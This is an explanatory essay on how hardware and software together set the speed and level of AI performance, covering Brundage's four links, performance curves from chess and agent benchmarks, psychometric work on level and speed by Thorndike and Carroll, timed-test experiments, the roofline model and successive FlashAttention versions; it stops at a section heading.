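# How hardware and software jointly determine the speed and level of AI performance

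## The claim that hardware and software each affect both speed and level

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can improve in speed, by finishing the same task sooner, or in level, by succeeding at harder tasks. Better hardware or better software can produce either gain. This form of the claim comes from *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2016), a short workshop paper that offers it as material for building a model of how AI advances.

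*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program that shows both kinds of gain. The program has a neural network that suggests moves for a position and a search that tries out continuations before the program chooses a move. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to take about 64% of the points between them. With no search, the program played at 1,658 Elo. With 100,000 searches per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less on a consumer graphics card, the same network played at 3,251.

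If that program runs on a chip twice as fast and still does 100,000 searches, it makes moves of the same quality in half the time. If it still gets five seconds, it can do about 200,000 searches and plays somewhat better. The owner decides which gain to take. Braun measured thinking in searches rather than seconds because, with the number of searches fixed, a faster machine shortens the wait without changing the rating.

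Software changes can also improve either speed or level. Exploring sixteen continuations at once instead of one cut the length of a match from about 18 minutes to under two, with any loss of strength too small to measure in that match. Braun also ran five training campaigns, changing the network's design and training method. The last campaign produced a stronger player in 2.5 days than the previous one had in three, with both players limited to 64 searches per move.

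Here, hardware means the machines that do the computing: chips, memory and the links between them. Software means everything that determines what the machines compute, from the learning algorithm down to the low-level code that runs on a chip. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Compute is the total number of operations used in a training run or a task.

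FLOP/s is a useful summary of a machine, but it leaves out memory and communication between chips. In November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI introduced an index that counts those too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

Training sets a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) from data, and inference is running the finished model. Braun spent the 2.5 days on training, and every move the program has made since is inference. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A language model's loss is its average prediction error on text, so lower is better. Loss is easy to measure and researchers rely on it heavily, but it isn't the same as level. Braun's network also had a loss, for predicting moves and results, and his system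 once promoted a new network because its loss was lower, even though it was about 270 Elo weaker than the old one.

### Reading speed and level off one curve

The performance curve shows both speed and level. Its horizontal axis is the time allowed, and its vertical axis is the share of tasks of a given difficulty that the system completes within that time. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) uses the name "performance profile" for a similar curve, which plots output quality against computation time, and traces the idea to 1980s work on "anytime" algorithms. A user can interrupt these algorithms at any moment, and their answers improve the longer they run. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed how to build larger systems from them.

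*Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) describes two ways to cut such a graph. A vertical cut shows the quality reached in a fixed time, and a horizontal cut shows the time needed to reach a fixed quality.

Two current AI agents show why the choice of cut matters. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, gave fifteen models 85 hard programming tasks drawn from scientific simulation codes, with an hour for each task. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 finished close together, but their curves have very different shapes:

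| Time allowed | Astra, tasks solved | Fable 5.1, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 49.6% | 25.9% |
| 20 minutes | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| 60 minutes | 63.1% | 67.1% |

The curves cross at about 31 minutes. Astra reaches a 50% success rate faster, in roughly ten minutes, while Fable takes between ten and twenty. Speeds can be compared only at a success rate that both systems reach, so they can't be compared at 65%, which Astra doesn't reach within the hour.

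Geng and colleagues reconstructed the curves from one-hour runs, and an agent that knew it had only ten minutes might have worked differently. Fable attempted each task only once, so its four-point lead at the end is weak evidence of a higher level. The large gap at ten minutes is better evidence of a difference in speed.

Level should be measured at the right-hand end of the curve, where extra time no longer helps. Measuring further to the left mixes level with speed and can mislead badly. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write useful training tasks for other models. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes, so much of its apparent lack of ability in the shorter run was a lack of time. The agent needs time to try a draft task on the target model, see how often the model passes, and adjust the difficulty.

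Each curve covers tasks of one difficulty, so describing level fully requires a family of curves, with lower curves for harder tasks. The system's level is the greatest difficulty at which its curve reaches the chosen standard. Difficulty is commonly graded by how long a task takes a person. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) summarises the method of Kwa and colleagues (2025), who fit a curve of success against human time and report the point where predicted success falls to one half, the "50% time horizon". The horizon measures how long tasks take people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

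The performance curve also shows what a faster machine can and can't do for a finished system. Suppose the system solves a share p(n) of the tasks once it has carried out n operations. On a machine that does r useful operations per second, the share solved by time t is

P(t) = p(r × t).

Doubling r halves the time the system takes to reach each success rate within its range, so it solves more tasks by a tight deadline. The maximum success rate stays the same. Raising it requires changing p, the software, which includes a trained model's parameters.

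The formula is an idealisation in at least two respects. Agents don't spend all their time computing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed agents using fifteen models on three-hour computer tasks and found that they spent 48–76% of each run waiting for the model and the rest on the programs and files they were working with. Faster AI chips shorten only the time spent waiting for the model. The tests also measured the number of steps an agent needs separately from the time each step takes, which total running time combines. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than the 68 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but each of its steps took 141 seconds. It came fourth with a three-hour limit but would have come ninth with a one-hour limit.

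The other problem is that some programs keep improving with more thinking time, with no visible limit. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested Obscuro, a program for a chess variant with a partly hidden board, against copies of itself with half the thinking time. The copy with more time scored 56.4% of the points when it had an eighth of a second per move against a sixteenth, and 52.3% when it had sixteen seconds against eight. The gains shrink but continue, so "ample time" for a program like this is a practical cut-off that somebody has to choose, and the level depends slightly on that choice.

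### Brundage's four links

Brundage described four connections between hardware and software progress.

He first said that faster machines let a given algorithm reach a higher level "in many cases", and his example was deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Faster chips allowed researchers to train networks with more parameters on more data in a reasonable amount of time, and the bigger networks solved harder tasks. This fits the point about the top of the curve, because a faster machine lets the same learning algorithm produce a different model, with a different p. According to Epoch AI, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took two weeks to train, and xAI's Colossus supercomputer could repeat the run in under two hours. A laboratory could use Colossus to train the same GPT-3 in that shorter time, or it could train for the full two weeks and spend more than 160 times as much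 compute on a better model. The second option is closer to what laboratories have done.

The next link is parallel software. A program written for one processor gains nothing from a second until someone works out how to split the job, share intermediate results and combine the pieces. Brundage cited DistBelief, a 2012 system that spread the training of neural networks over large clusters, and Gorila, which did the same in 2015 for networks that learn by trial and error. Splitting a job can also make a program perform worse. When Braun's program explores sixteen continuations at once, it chooses each without knowing how the others turned out. This lowered its playing strength by about 235 Elo at 100 searches per move, and by about 45 Elo, which is within the noise, at 1,000.

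A more efficient algorithm on the same hardware, or a faster machine running the same software, does the same task to the same standard in less time. Brundage borrowed the terms "level" and "speed" from the psychologist John B. Carroll, who used them to classify human abilities, and concluded that hardware and software can each contribute to both.

That conclusion covers four cases, and the paper supports one of them less well than the others. It explains how hardware raises level, how hardware raises speed and how software raises speed. On how software raises level, it offers only a remark that parallel programs can improve performance by using more machines, and an estimate by Katja Grace (2013) that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware in several fields. The paper doesn't give a mechanism, but one follows from Epoch AI's definition of software progress as a fall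 in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. A laboratory that needs less compute to match its old model can use the compute it saves to train a stronger one.

The last link is indirect. Faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time, so they find better algorithms sooner. This improves the next generation of software, not the performance of existing systems. It also makes it harder to attribute gains to either hardware or software. If a new algorithm came out of ten thousand trial runs on a large cluster, some of the software gain is due to the cluster.

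Brundage called his account qualitative and the four links "building blocks of a possible model". He argued that such a model should treat hardware as a separate variable and allow for uncertainty about how it will develop. The model's structure and numbers would have to come from measurements of how fast AI had progressed and how that progress depended on hardware, research effort and the supply of data. He also warned against speaking of a single "state of the art", since one algorithm can give quite different results on a home computer and on the world's largest cluster.

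### Better chips and more chips

"Hardware progress" can mean that each chip got better or that somebody bought more of them. The compute in a training run is a product:

compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time,

where utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the program actually achieves. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. (Utilisation may have crept up as well, but only 22 models had usable figures.) In multiplicative terms, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth. Buying more chips accounts for about 40%, and the remaining third comes from waiting longer, which isn't hardware progress in any sense.

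The number of chips and the power of each chip usually grow together. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Adding chips takes more money and electricity, and it helps only as far as parallel software can spread the work, so it depends on Brundage's second link. Better chips, by contrast, provide more computation for the same money. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

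Improvements in chip speed usually depend on software as well as hardware. Part of the gain has come from arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the rate of operations, and common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. Chip designers had to build circuits for the shorter numbers, and AI developers had to keep the rounding from ruining their models. Braun's chess network can run mostly on 8-bit arithmetic because he simulated the rounding during training, so the network could adapt to it.

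## Level and speed in tests of human ability

Brundage's two terms come from mental testing, where a single score often mixes several things. Someone who gets thirty questions right in half an hour may have answered easy ones quickly or solved hard ones that most people can't. In the 1920s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike and his group at Columbia University, including Bregman, proposed in *The Measurement of Intelligence* to measure separately how hard a task a person can do (level, or altitude), how many tasks of equal difficulty the person can do (extent), and how long each one takes (speed).

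Most of the book is about difficulty, which has no ready-made unit, whereas speed can be measured in seconds and extent in counts. Thorndike and colleagues called one task harder than another if fewer people in a given group could do it, provided that everyone had enough time that more wouldn't increase the number who succeeded. Without that condition, a task that is merely long would look hard because slower people wouldn't finish it. They also required that the people who succeeded rank higher in intellect than those who failed, to guard against questions that mislead clever people. This is somewhat circular because it requires a prior ranking of intellect. At first they took that ranking from common opinion, defining intellect as whatever separated Aristotle and Plato from the least able Athenians of their day, and they admitted that they had left this loose on purpose.

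One diagram shows a person's intellect as a grid of 320 tasks, in twenty rows that get harder toward the top. The squares for tasks the person couldn't do are shaded, and the others contain the time each task took. Level is how high the unshaded squares reach, and speed is given by the times in them.

They first wrote that a person who does the same tasks as another in less time has a "better" intellect, then changed the word to "quicker" to avoid implying that speed can be weighed against level. They still thought level was more important, because nothing can replace it. If a job needs twenty tasks a minute and the best available person does ten, an employer can also hire five ordinary people who do two each. If nobody available can do a task at all, hiring more of the same people doesn't help. This argument holds only for work that can be divided. A chess player with one minute left can't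 split a move among five other people, so speed is as hard to replace there as level.

### Carroll's level factors and speed factors

Unlike Thorndike, who planned a way to measure one person, Carroll wanted to map the abilities in which people differ. For *Human Cognitive Abilities* (Carroll, 1993), he used factor analysis to reanalyse more than 460 data sets from earlier studies, including test scores, school marks and ratings of competence.

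Factor analysis starts from correlations. Suppose several hundred people take twenty tests. If those who do well on vocabulary also tend to do well on reading and spelling, but not especially well at rotating shapes in their heads, the analyst supposes that the three verbal tests draw on a common source, called a factor. The method estimates how many factors are needed to reproduce the correlations and how strongly each test depends on each factor, which is called its loading. *John Carroll's Views on Intelligence* quotes Carroll's example of a test with loadings of 0.6 on a general factor, 0.5 on fluid intelligence (roughly, reasoning with unfamiliar material), 0.4 on a verbal factor and 0.3 on induction. If the factors are independent, the squared loadings give the share of the differences between people's scores that each factor accounts for, here 36%, 25%, 16% and 9%. The other 14% is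 specific to that test or is error. The analyst names the factors after looking at which tests load on each one.

Carroll arranged his factors in three layers, with general ability at the top, eight broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. He also sorted them into level factors and speed factors. Level factors come from tasks that can be ranked by difficulty, where people differ in how difficult a task they can do, while speed factors come from tasks where people differ in how fast they finish. He suggested that the distinction between level and speed might be the broadest possible classification of mental tasks.

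In a chapter of *The Influence of Cognitive Psychology on Testing* (Ronning, Glover and colleagues, 1987), Carroll argued that to define an ability, a tester should find the point at which each person's success gives way to failure, and relate those thresholds to whatever makes the tasks hard. His clearest case was a 1919 test of musical pitch. The listener hears two tones and says whether the second is higher or lower. The gap between them runs from 30 cycles per second, about a semitone, down to half a cycle. Carroll plotted the success of 1,082 people, mostly college students, against the size of the gap. Guessing gives 50%, so he set the threshold at 75%. The best tenth of the listeners reached that threshold at a gap of about 1.25 cycles, and the worst tenth at about 20.

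It is easy to see what makes an item hard in the pitch test, but this takes more work in most tests. When 119 tenth graders counted the blocks in drawings of piles, all of them correctly counted a sample drawing with no hidden blocks, but only 39% and 19% correctly counted two drawings with many hidden blocks. Carroll concluded that the test mainly measures the ability to picture hidden blocks. This improves on Thorndike's definition of difficulty, which is little more than the rarity of success, because it identifies what makes the task hard and therefore what ability the task requires.

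The scheme fitted speed less well. Carroll noticed that many of his factors "refer mainly to the speed of performance of simple cognitive tasks", such as checking whether two symbols match, and that these tasks cannot be usefully ordered by difficulty. So he proposed a different curve for them, with response speed instead of difficulty on the horizontal axis. It shows the probability that a person responds within a given time, for example 400, 300 or 200 milliseconds. The curve falls as the time limit gets shorter, and a faster person's curve starts to fall at a shorter limit.

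Carroll's speed factors mostly reflect how quickly people do easy tasks. How quickly they solve hard problems is a different quantity, and it behaves differently.

### Two formulas and a change of places

For level, Carroll used a formula from item response theory, a statistical theory of test questions:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−1.7a(θ − b)])

P is the probability that a person solves an item, θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The slope a sets how sharply P falls as items get harder, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. If guessing is impossible and the difficulty equals the person's ability, P is one half. The formula does not include time, so a tester who applies it to a timed test assumes that the time limit made no difference.

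The counterpart for speed describes how long the person takes. Engelhardt and Goldhammer (2019), in *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information*, split the time into a part due to the item, a part due to the person and a remainder that neither explains. In its usual form the model works with logarithms:

log T = β − τ + ε

T is the time taken, β is the item's time demand, τ is the person's speed and ε is the remainder. Because of the logarithm, a difference in τ corresponds to a ratio of times. With natural logarithms, a person whose τ is 0.69 higher than another's takes half as long on every item, whether the item usually takes ten seconds or ten minutes.

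Together, the formulas show how a time limit can reverse a ranking. Suppose Ana has an ability of 1 and Ben has an ability of 0.5, but Ben works twice as fast. Their test has ten easy items (b = −1) followed by ten hard ones (b = 1), with a = 1 and no guessing. Ana takes 60 seconds on each easy item and 180 on each hard one, while Ben takes 30 and 90.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving an easy item | 97% | 93% |
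| Chance of solving a hard item | 50% | 30% |
| Time needed for the whole test | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Expected score with no limit | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Expected score with a 20-minute limit | 11.2 | 12.3 |

When the twenty minutes run out, Ana has finished the easy items and only three of the hard ones. Her level and speed haven't changed, but the score now depends on both, and Ben scores higher. That ranking is right for an employer who needs answers within twenty minutes, but wrong for one who wants the hard problems solved.

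### What a time limit does to real test-takers

The example assumes that Ana keeps to her usual pace and ignores the clock, but Gonthier (2023) found in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* that real people don't. A test is "speeded" if its time limit affects people's scores. The experiment used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The test-taker picks the missing figure from eight options, and the problems get harder as the test goes on.

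Gonthier randomly assigned 295 French university students to do eighteen of these problems with no time limit, a twenty-minute limit or a ten-minute limit. Students with a limit saw a countdown beside each problem.

| | No limit | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the problems | 11.9 min | 10.1 min | 8.0 min |
| Average number right, out of 18 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Correlation between a student's score and time per problem | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

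The twenty-minute limit lowered the average score by d = 0.35, or 0.35 times the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation), even though more than nine in ten of the untimed students finished in less than twenty minutes. The ten-minute limit lowered it by 0.59. The difference between the two timed groups, 0.21, was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Running out of time explains very little of this. The twenty-minute group failed to reach only four of nearly 1,800 problems, and the ten-minute group failed to reach forty. Both timed groups hurried from the start, averaging about 21 seconds on the first problem, compared with 30 for the untimed group. The average student in the twenty-minute group finished with half the time left. Hurrying was reasonable, since the students couldn't know how long the later problems would take.

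Hurrying accounts for only part of the loss. When Gonthier compared answers that had taken equally long, those given under a time limit were still less accurate. Students with a time limit were also less confident, and those in the ten-minute group reported less often that they had worked out the missing figure before looking at the options. Gonthier attributes this to students settling for an answer on weaker evidence, checking it less or taking in less of the problem. Anxiety may have contributed too, but he didn't measure it.

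This result complicates the definition of level as success with ample time. The twenty-minute group had ample time by any ordinary standard and still solved 1.2 fewer problems. "Ample" has to mean both that the time limit is long enough and that the test-taker doesn't feel hurried.

The students with the highest scores changed their pace the most. Without a limit, they were the slow ones. Gonthier's model puts a student two standard deviations above the average in ability about 26 seconds per problem behind a student two below it, and the extra time went mostly to hard problems. With ten minutes for the test, the difference shrank to about eight seconds, and even that could be chance. (Some of the extra time is probably persistence. Students who said they enjoyed hard thinking also took longer and scored higher when they had no limit.)

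Oddly, the gap in scores between strong and weak students stayed about the same. Accuracy also fell as much on easy problems as on hard ones, although students cut their time most on the hard ones. Gonthier suggests that the last stretch of time on a very hard problem does little to improve accuracy. Earlier studies had also found that time limits barely change how test-takers rank, so a reversal like Ana and Ben's seems to be uncommon in practice, at least with mild limits. Gonthier's evidence on ranking is indirect, because each student took only one version of the test. He inferred that rankings were stable because scores tracked working memory and motivation about equally well in all three groups.

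### Fast on easy problems, slow on hard ones

The best students can be slow, even though experts are often quick. Engelhardt and Goldhammer distinguish two comparisons that are easy to confuse: one person working at different speeds, and different people who each choose their own pace. A person who is made to work faster makes more mistakes, but among people who choose their own pace, the faster ones may do better, worse or the same.

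Whether faster people do better on a test depends on the task. In earlier studies, faster readers were more likely to answer reading questions correctly, but on problem-solving tasks slower people were more often right. One explanation is practice. Good readers recognise words automatically, which takes little time and leaves their attention free for the meaning. The steps for solving an unfamiliar problem can't be automatic, so the solver has to work through them deliberately, and a quick answer often means that the person gave up. Chess experts, whose visual perception of the game had become automatic over years of practice, were four times as fast as novices on a visual chess task.

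Difficulty matters in the same way. Quicker answers are more often correct when able people work on easy items, and more often wrong when less able people work on hard items. This is a problem for the response-time model, which gives each person a single speed τ for the whole test. A student who is quick on the first problems and slow on the last has no single speed, and an average would hide how well the student adjusts their pace.

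### Whether speed is part of intelligence

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether to count speed as part of intelligence. The intuitive argument for counting it is that if two people get the same answers right, the faster one seems more intelligent. Some of the Wechsler intelligence tests reflect this intuition by awarding bonus points for quick answers. Arthur Jensen went further and speculated that mental speed reflects basic properties of the nervous system that underlie general intelligence.

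Mental speed and reasoning ability are correlated. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023) gave 200 young adults a timed reasoning test and a reaction task. Participants saw one, two or four boxes and pressed the matching key as fast as possible when a plus sign appeared in one of them. Those with shorter reaction times tended to reason better, with a correlation of −0.42 between reaction time and reasoning. The correlation was slightly weaker after the researchers statistically removed the effect of the time limit.

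They also split reaction time into a basic part, which doesn't depend on the number of boxes, and a part that grows with it. Once the effect of the time limit was removed, only the growing part was related to reasoning. The basic part was related to how much the time limit affected a person's score, which suggests that basic speed helps people meet the deadline but doesn't help them reason.

The corrected correlation may still include some of the effect of the time limit. Borter and colleagues estimated that effect from the later items in each part of the test, which some people never reached. But Gonthier found that a time limit lowers accuracy from the first item onward, and called measures based on unreached items "fundamentally flawed".

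Speed may also help to produce level. Solving a hard problem means holding several partial results in mind, and a person who works faster is less likely to forget the first before reaching the last. In *The Nature of the Influence of Speed on Adult Age Differences*, Salthouse tested this on adults aged 18 to over 80 in two studies, each with more than 240 people. Older people were slower and less accurate, and slower mental operations appeared to account for part of the link between age and accuracy. If that's right, level depends partly on speed, and giving older people unlimited time wouldn't fully restore their accuracy. But comparing people of different ages can't rule out a third factor that declines with age and reduces both speed and accuracy.

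Mashburn et al. (2023) argue that the ability to control attention explains differences in intelligence better than mental speed does. Someone whose mind wanders will react late when a plus sign appears and will also lose track of a hard problem, so speed and intelligence would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Opponents of counting speed as part of ability also point out that speed isn't one ability. The scheme of abilities that grew out of Carroll's work has separate speed factors for simple mental tasks, reactions and decisions, movement, and memory retrieval. Gonthier notes that speed on complex reasoning doesn't fit neatly under any of them. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, lists the nature and measurement of these speed factors among the open questions. A person's pace also depends on caution, motivation and personality.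 And two timed tests may correlate partly because both are timed, which makes speed look more central than it is.

Carroll's hierarchy places speed factors under general ability, along with reasoning and memory. It is based on factor analysis, which shows which scores rise and fall together but doesn't explain why. Carroll believed in the general factor, but McGrew quotes him conceding that it might be a "mathematical artifact".

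Part of the disagreement is about terminology, which experiments can't settle. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that speed on simple tasks goes with a higher level of ability, while speed on hard problems often doesn't. Rewarding speed on hard problems therefore risks penalising the slower work that makes able people good at them. Gonthier advises against time limits when a test is meant to measure the most someone can do, particularly in assessing gifted children. He considers a mild limit acceptable when a researcher only needs a rough ranking of people of moderate ability, and often better than cutting the test down to a few items.

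## How an algorithm and a machine combine to set running time

The running time of a program has fewer causes than a person's pace on a test. For a fixed piece of work on one machine, rearranging the formula for compute gives

time = operations ÷ (peak rate × utilisation).

The algorithm sets the number of operations, and the chip sets the peak rate, which is the FLOP/s it would reach if its arithmetic circuits were never idle. Utilisation, the fraction of that peak actually achieved, depends on both, because a program that keeps one chip's circuits busy may leave another's idle some of the time.

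Suppose a training run needs 10^21 operations, and the machine has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation. It does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations takes 14.5 days, as does the old algorithm on a machine with twice the peak rate and the same utilisation. The new algorithm on the new machine takes 7.2 days. The two gains multiply because running time is the number of operations divided by the number of useful operations the machine does per second.

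The speedups from a better algorithm and a faster chip multiply only if neither change affects utilisation, and a faster chip often does. The table includes a case where utilisation falls to 25% on the new chip.

| Change | Days | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 1× |
| Half the operations | 14.5 | 2× |
| Twice the peak rate, 40% utilisation | 14.5 | 2× |
| Both | 7.2 | 4× |
| Twice the peak rate, 25% utilisation | 23.1 | 1.25× |
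| Twice the peak rate, 25% utilisation, half the operations | 11.6 | 2.5× |

That fall to 25% is exactly what would happen if the new chip did arithmetic twice as fast but waited just as long for data. If the old chip spends 40% of its time computing at full rate and 60% waiting, then 11.6 of the 28.9 days go to arithmetic and 17.4 to waiting. The new chip cuts the arithmetic to 5.8 days, so the run takes 23.1 days, a quarter of which is arithmetic. Under the same assumption, an algorithm with half the arithmetic and just as much waiting would also speed up the run by only 1.25×. The last row of the table therefore requires an algorithm that halves the waiting too.

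If engineers then rewrite the program and get utilisation on the new chip back to 40%, the run speeds up by another 1.6×. They changed only software, but much of that gain depended on having the faster chip.

### Why chips wait for data

A chip keeps most of its data in a large main memory beside the arithmetic circuits and has to fetch each number before using it. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can fetch per second. A well-written program fetches the next batch of data while it computes on the current one, and then whichever activity is slower sets the pace. The roofline model, which Williams and colleagues introduced in 2009, expresses this as

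attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves. The attainable rate of operations rises in proportion to intensity until it reaches the processor's peak, then stays flat. The point where it levels off, called the ridge, is the peak rate divided by the memory bandwidth. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a processor that can do 10^12 operations and fetch 50 billion bytes per second, which puts its ridge at 20 operations per byte. A program below the ridge is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up, while a program above the ridge is compute-bound.

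Language models do both compute-bound and memory-bound work. When a model processes a prompt, it handles all the tokens in parallel and uses each parameter many times after fetching it once, so the work is usually compute-bound. It then generates the answer one token at a time and has to fetch all its parameters again for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the intensity of this step at one to two operations per byte.

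A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up about 16 billion bytes. Each token needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 16 billion operations. *GQLA* (2026), which proposes a form of attention that can adapt to different chips, puts the ridge of NVIDIA's H800 chip, its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth, at about 295 operations per byte. A chip with that ridge and a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s fetches about 3.4 trillion bytes a second. It would take 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token but about 4,700 microseconds to fetch the parameters, so it would use about a third of one percent of its peak arithmetic rate. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) also divides the bytes to fetch by the bandwidth to get a lower bound on the time per token, but it counts the cache, the data the model stores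 about earlier text, as well as the parameters.

Operators raise utilisation by batching, or generating tokens for many users at once so that each fetched parameter serves all of them. With 64 users the intensity rises to about 64, still well below 295. Batching lets a chip serve more people, but it doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner. It also helps less with reading the cache, because each user's conversation has its own.

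Another remedy uses extra arithmetic to save time. NVIDIA describes multi-token prediction, in which the system guesses up to three additional tokens and checks them together. If the guesses are right, one pass through the parameters yields several tokens. If they're wrong, the extra operations are wasted, but the circuits would have been idle anyway. Measured by the number of operations, the method looks less efficient, even though the user gets the text faster.

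NVIDIA's H100 chip has faster arithmetic and more memory bandwidth than the A100 before it, but arithmetic improved more. A program therefore has to do more arithmetic per byte of data moved to reach the H100's peak speed. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, this left a larger share of token generation limited by bandwidth.

According to *GQLA*, the export-restricted H20-3e has about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic rate but more memory bandwidth, which puts its ridge point near 31 operations per byte. Under the roofline model, it should generate text for a single user at least as fast as the H800 but process a long prompt up to seven times more slowly. A program tuned for the H800 can become compute-bound on the H20-3e and leave part of its memory bandwidth unused.

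### Rewriting attention to fit the chip

The best-known software for reducing data movement is FlashAttention. It speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. Each token has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The program compares a token's query with every token's key to get a row of scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's output is the average of the values, using those weights. With N tokens, there are N × N scores.

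A straightforward attention program writes the whole table of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes out the weights, and reads those back for the averaging. With 32,768 tokens and two-byte numbers, the table for each of a model's many attention "heads" takes up 2.1 billion bytes, while the queries, keys, values and outputs, each a list of 128 numbers, together take up about 34 million. The four passes move 8 bytes per score, against 512 operations of matrix arithmetic, so the intensity is 64 operations per byte. On a chip with its ridge at 295, utilisation can't exceed 22%.

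FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never writes the table of attention scores to main memory. It cuts the work into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory on the chip itself and finishes with each block before fetching the next. The softmax makes this difficult. It subtracts the row's largest score from every score, to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and then divides each exponential by their sum over the row. Both the largest score and the sum depend on the whole row, but the program has only part of the row at a time.

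The solution is to keep running totals and correct them. Suppose a row has the scores 1 and 2 in the first block and 3 in the second. After the first block, the largest score is 2 and the sum is e^(−1) + e^0 = 1.368. The second block raises the largest score to 3, so the program multiplies the old sum by e^(2−3) and adds e^0, which gives 1.503. Computing e^(−2) + e^(−1) + e^0 all at once gives the same result. The program corrects the running total of the values in the same way and divides it by the sum at the end. Apart from rounding, the result is identical to that of ordinary attention, so the model runs faster with no change in quality.

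During training, FlashAttention does more arithmetic than the ordinary method. Calculating how to adjust the parameters requires the attention scores again, and FlashAttention recomputes them because that is faster than storing and fetching them. The recomputation adds a fifth matrix multiplication to the four already needed for that calculation.

Dao's second version of FlashAttention (2023) spread the work better across the chip. The third, by Shah and colleagues (2024), was written for the H100 generation and overlapped different kinds of work. The fourth, *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026), deals with the H100's successor, the B200, whose parts have improved unevenly. According to the paper, peak 16-bit arithmetic rose from 1 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the H100 to 2.25 × 10^15 on the B200, nearly all of it in the circuits for matrix multiplication. In each of the chip's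 processing units, those circuits do 8,192 operations per clock cycle, up from 4,096. The circuits that compute exponentials still do 16 operations per cycle, and the on-chip memory still delivers 128 bytes per cycle.

For a typical block, the matrix multiplications would take 2,048 cycles at the H100's rates but take 1,024 on the B200, while the exponentials take 1,024 at either chip's rates. A program that did the two jobs in turn would go from 3,072 cycles to 2,048, so doubling the matrix rate would make it only 1.5× faster. Only a program that overlaps the two jobs perfectly gets the full 2× gain, and on the B200 neither job has time to spare because both take equally long.

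FlashAttention-4 therefore works on two blocks at once, running one through the matrix circuits while it computes the softmax of the other. It also approximates 10–25% of the exponentials in each row with a polynomial, using the chip's general arithmetic units instead of the dedicated circuits. The polynomial's maximum error is about 600 times that of the dedicated circuits, but rounding to 16 bits introduces a much larger error in either case. After rounding, the two methods agree to within the last binary digit on 99% of inputs. Finally, the program skips correcting the running totals unless the largest score has risen enough to matter, and makes any remaining correction at the end.

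With these changes, Zadouri and colleagues reached up to 1.613 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 71% utilisation. Their code ran up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library on the same chip. Engineers couldn't reuse the third version unchanged because the B200 doesn't support the H100's matrix instructions. NVIDIA also addressed the same bottleneck in hardware by doubling the rate of exponentials in the B300, the next chip in the family.

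In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) raised average throughput on the B200 by another 7.3% over 24 test cases. The forward computation ran 13% faster when every token could attend to every other. When tokens could attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, it ran 1.5% slower, and all the benefit came in the backward computation used for training.

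All these figures are for attention alone. If attention takes a fifth of a training run and becomes 1.3 times as fast, the whole run becomes about 1.05 times as fast. Gains multiply when each one speeds up the entire run, but speeding up one part saves time only in proportion to that part's share of the run.

### Shorter numbers

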